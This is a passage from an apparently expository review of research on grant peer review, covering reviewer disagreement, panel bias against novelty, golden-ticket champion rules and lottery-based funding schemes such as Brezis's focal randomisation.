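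Lane and colleagues think reviewers worry more about funding a bad project than about missing a good one. Another explanation is that critics often identify a specific flaw. An evaluator who sees a colleague's 3 may look for the flaw and find it, whereas a 9 doesn't suggest anything to look for. If so, some of the reductions in score are useful corrections. The experiment varied the scores that reviewers saw, not the novelty of the projects, so its results apply to original ideas only to the extent that those ideas divide reviewers.

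### A preference for moderate novelty

Company panels often decide by discussion rather than by formula. Dahlander, Criscuolo and colleagues (2017), in *The biases that keep good R&D projects from getting funded*, studied 556 funding applications at a professional service firm with offices in 37 countries. Its panels of managers and engineers gave little or no money to proposals they considered too incremental or too novel. The projects that did best stretched the firm's existing skills to meet growing client demand.

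The projects considered "too novel" included some that strayed far from the firm's main business or looked hard to sell, so the panels may have been judging feasibility and fit as much as originality. It's also unclear whether the members preferred moderate novelty or compromised on it. If some members want safe projects and others want radical ones, the median voter theorem predicts a choice somewhere in the middle, which is also what a panel would choose if every member liked moderately novel projects best.

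Panels can also compromise by funding part of a project, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't allow. In a fictional meeting that Dahlander and colleagues wrote to illustrate what they had observed, a panel disagrees about a plan for quieter intensive care rooms and agrees to fund 30% of it. But for some projects, 30% of the budget buys nothing useful, so this kind of compromise may cause an unusual project to fail.

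One panel had to assess more than 60 proposals in a single meeting. Panels with only 30 to assess funded three times as many highly novel projects, perhaps because unfamiliar ideas take longer to understand. Proposals in smaller batches may also have faced less competition for money, which would help novel projects even if nobody read them more carefully. Panels whose members had more varied expertise were also more willing to fund very novel projects.

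Panels were less open to novelty when the applicant worked in the same location as a panel member. Dahlander and colleagues suggest that members feared looking biased, or feared that a colleague's strange project would fail and hurt their own reputation. The person who knows an applicant best may therefore be reluctant to act as a champion, although venture capital firms rely on such champions.

### Scientists who like disagreement

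Carson and colleagues studied how scientists would turn reviewers' scores into funding decisions if the scientists made the decisions instead of a formula. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants and asked each to rank the proposals within four sets of four. The titles and abstracts were real, but Carson's team made up the 30 reviewer scores for each proposal and displayed their average and spread.

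The average score mattered most by far to participants, but between proposals with the same average, they tended to prefer the one with more reviewer disagreement. The NIH's method considers only the average. A one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's average made participants 18 percentage points more likely to choose it, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of its scores added 1.8 points. A proposal with that much more variance could score about a tenth of a point lower on average and remain just as attractive.

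That preference is mild, but it can change the ranking because many proposals have nearly identical averages. Two proposals in the experiment each averaged 6.3, with variances of 3.3 and 9.5. The NIH's method would put both near the middle of the ranking. Under the scientists' preferences, the one that divided reviewers more would rise to the 63rd percentile and the other would drop to the 44th.

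Participants who had worked on topics closer to a proposal's gave disagreement more weight. Carson and colleagues applied the preferences of these relative experts to four sets of scores, three of them from experiments by other researchers. About 10% of the funded places would have gone to different proposals, compared with 4 to 6% when they used the preferences of all the participants. The experiment can't show whether the new choices would have been better, because the NIH doesn't release the individual scores needed to compare disagreement with results.

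The budget also affected this preference. In a second experiment, 250 scientists chose four proposals out of ten and then learned that they could fund only three. The proposal they dropped tended to have a lower average score and more disagreement among reviewers than the ones they kept. When they could fund a fifth, they did not use the extra money to add a disputed proposal. Budget cuts may therefore hurt unusual research more than budget increases help it.

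In May 2025 The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, posted *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Hutchins, Dumlao and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of the study "Choose Your Moments", with a brief author response. In *Evaluation 2 of "Choose Your Moments"*, Hutchins (2025) calls it an interesting study of how reviewers' scores affect funding decisions.

The preference for disagreement is harder to interpret because 144 of the 313 participants said they rarely or never opened the abstracts, yet they liked disagreement about as much as those who always did. They knew little more than a proposal's title and scores, so they can't have noticed a promising idea in a disputed proposal. Presumably they believed that good science divides people. The experiment couldn't test whether this belief is right, because the disagreement was artificial.

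These scientists' choices are somewhat surprising, because they belong to the same profession as the reviewers who mark down risk and novelty. They may have been bolder because the grants were hypothetical. People may also react differently to a described flaw than to a colleague's low score, which comes without a reason. If so, a funder could keep its scoring system and ask a separate group to choose between proposals with similar averages.

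### Does disagreement indicate originality?

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments on peer review and argues that disagreement among reviewers needn't be noise or bias. Experts at the edge of a field have specialised in different methods and problems, so they notice different things about the same proposal. In well-established areas they share more training and standards, so their judgments should be closer. On this account, original proposals will tend to get more widely spread scores.

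Even if reviewers disagree more often about original proposals, a wide spread of scores isn't good evidence that a proposal is original. Suppose ten proposals out of a hundred are original. Reviewers disagree strongly about half of the original ones, and about a fifth of the rest because somebody read carelessly or the writing was unclear. They then disagree about 23 proposals, of which only five are original. Choosing from those 23 would raise the chance of finding an original proposal from 10% to about 22%, but most of them would still be ordinary.

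Small panels add another problem, because three reviewers' scores for a proposal will sometimes be far apart by chance. Even if reviewers disagreed equally about every proposal and their scores followed a normal distribution, the tenth of proposals with the highest variance would have at least 20 times the variance of the lowest tenth. With 30 independent reviewers, the ratio would be about two. Carson and colleagues' participants saw 30 scores per proposal, but an NIH proposal has only two to five reviewers who have studied it closely, and the rest of the panel hears from them before scoring.

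Some disagreement among reviewers is tactical. Carson and colleagues mention reports of NIH reviewers who inflated the scores of projects they liked and lowered those of competing ones. The NIH has since changed its scoring to discourage this, but rewarding disagreement would give reviewers new reasons to exaggerate.

Whether disagreement indicates value is a separate matter. In financial markets, prices adjust so that riskier investments offer higher expected returns. Franzoni and Stephan point out that science has no such mechanism, so a risky project may promise no more than a safe one. They also note that failed research rarely does harm beyond the money and time spent on it. This is a reason to tolerate failures when the possible gain is large, but a reviewer still has to judge how large it is. Some evidence comes from business, where Luca Gius reported in 2024 that disagreement among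 judges predicted the success of start-ups in venture competitions. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite this work in suggesting that funders put more weight on enthusiastic support and less on the mean score. However, start-ups can succeed without being original, and what predicts their success may not apply to biomedical research.

The most modest use of disagreement is to break ties. In one set of scores that Carson and colleagues reanalysed, five proposals near the cut-off for funding had the same average of 7. One had a variance of 4.7 and the others had variances of 1 or less. A funder choosing among such proposals can prefer the disputed one without lowering the average score of the proposals it funds.

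### Letting one reviewer rescue a proposal

Some foundations have tried a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal whatever the others think. It is a champion rule for grants, and it could get proposal B funded in the earlier example.

Supporters argue that negative reviews have too much influence. Carson and colleagues cite a finding by Jerrim and de Vries that one negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviews were good. But averaging would produce a large drop even if nobody gave the negative review extra weight. With three reviewers, one score of 2 instead of 8 lowers a proposal's average by two points, which is a lot when proposals have similar scores.

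In Carson and colleagues' own experiment, replacing a 5 with a 1 hurt a proposal about as much as replacing it with a 9 helped. They conclude that a funder could support riskier projects by giving some weight to the variance in scores, without letting anyone overrule the panel. But their participants were looking at other people's scores on a screen. In Lane's experiments, where evaluators could revise their own scores, low scores carried more weight than high ones. A golden ticket might be most useful for protecting a proposal's supporter from the pressure of those low scores.

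Like other champion rules, golden tickets can exhaust the budget if too many people have one, and a reviewer can use one on a pet project. Gius's result is about judges who disagreed, and doesn't show that the most enthusiastic judge was right.

Funders can also set money aside for risky research instead of changing how all panels work. The NIH does this on a small scale. In 2021 it made 106 awards under its programmes for high-risk, high-reward research, which Azoulay and Greenblatt put at 1.4% of the number of standard research grants and their equivalents that year.

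### Drawing lots

Brezis (2007), in *Focal randomisation*, proposes that funders accept the proposals that every reviewer ranks at the top, reject those that every reviewer ranks at the bottom, and draw lots among those that reviewers disagree about. Brezis distinguishes innovations, which apply known technology in new ways, from inventions, which are so new that nobody can foresee their value. Brezis argues that reviewers can judge innovations if they take the time, but that they undervalue inventions.

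The simplest version of the model has ten proposals and money for four. Seven are innovations, and reviewers value them correctly. The other three are inventions worth 90, 130 and 310, but reviewers value them at 80, 70 and 30. A normal panel funds the four best innovations, worth 705 in total. Under Brezis's scheme, the panel funds the three best innovations and one invention picked at random, for an average total of 737.

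The lottery does better only because of one outstanding project. It replaces an innovation worth 145 with an invention, and in two out of three draws the invention is worth less. If the best invention were worth under 215 instead of 310, the lottery would lose value on average. Venture capital firms make the same bet on heavy-tailed values when they use a champion rule.

The example also raises a doubt about using disagreement to decide which proposals enter the draw. In this version of the model, all reviewers think alike, and they give the best project the lowest of the ten scores. A lottery for disputed proposals would leave it out because nobody disputes it. It has a chance only because Brezis assumes that reviewers can recognise an invention even when they can't value it, and puts every invention in the draw. More realistic versions of the model allow reviewers to differ, but an idea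 that they all underestimate would still be rejected without dispute.

A broader lottery would avoid this problem. Boudreau concludes from the 52 experiments that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. A funder could use a panel only to remove unacceptable proposals, then draw lots among the rest. If 100 proposals pass and there is money for 20, each has a 20% chance, however unusual it is. This would help original proposals if panels usually rank them low, as Boudreau's evaluators did with highly novel ones in 2016. But if a panel favors novelty, as the NIH's renewal panels seem to, a lottery would remove the advantage that novel proposals already have.
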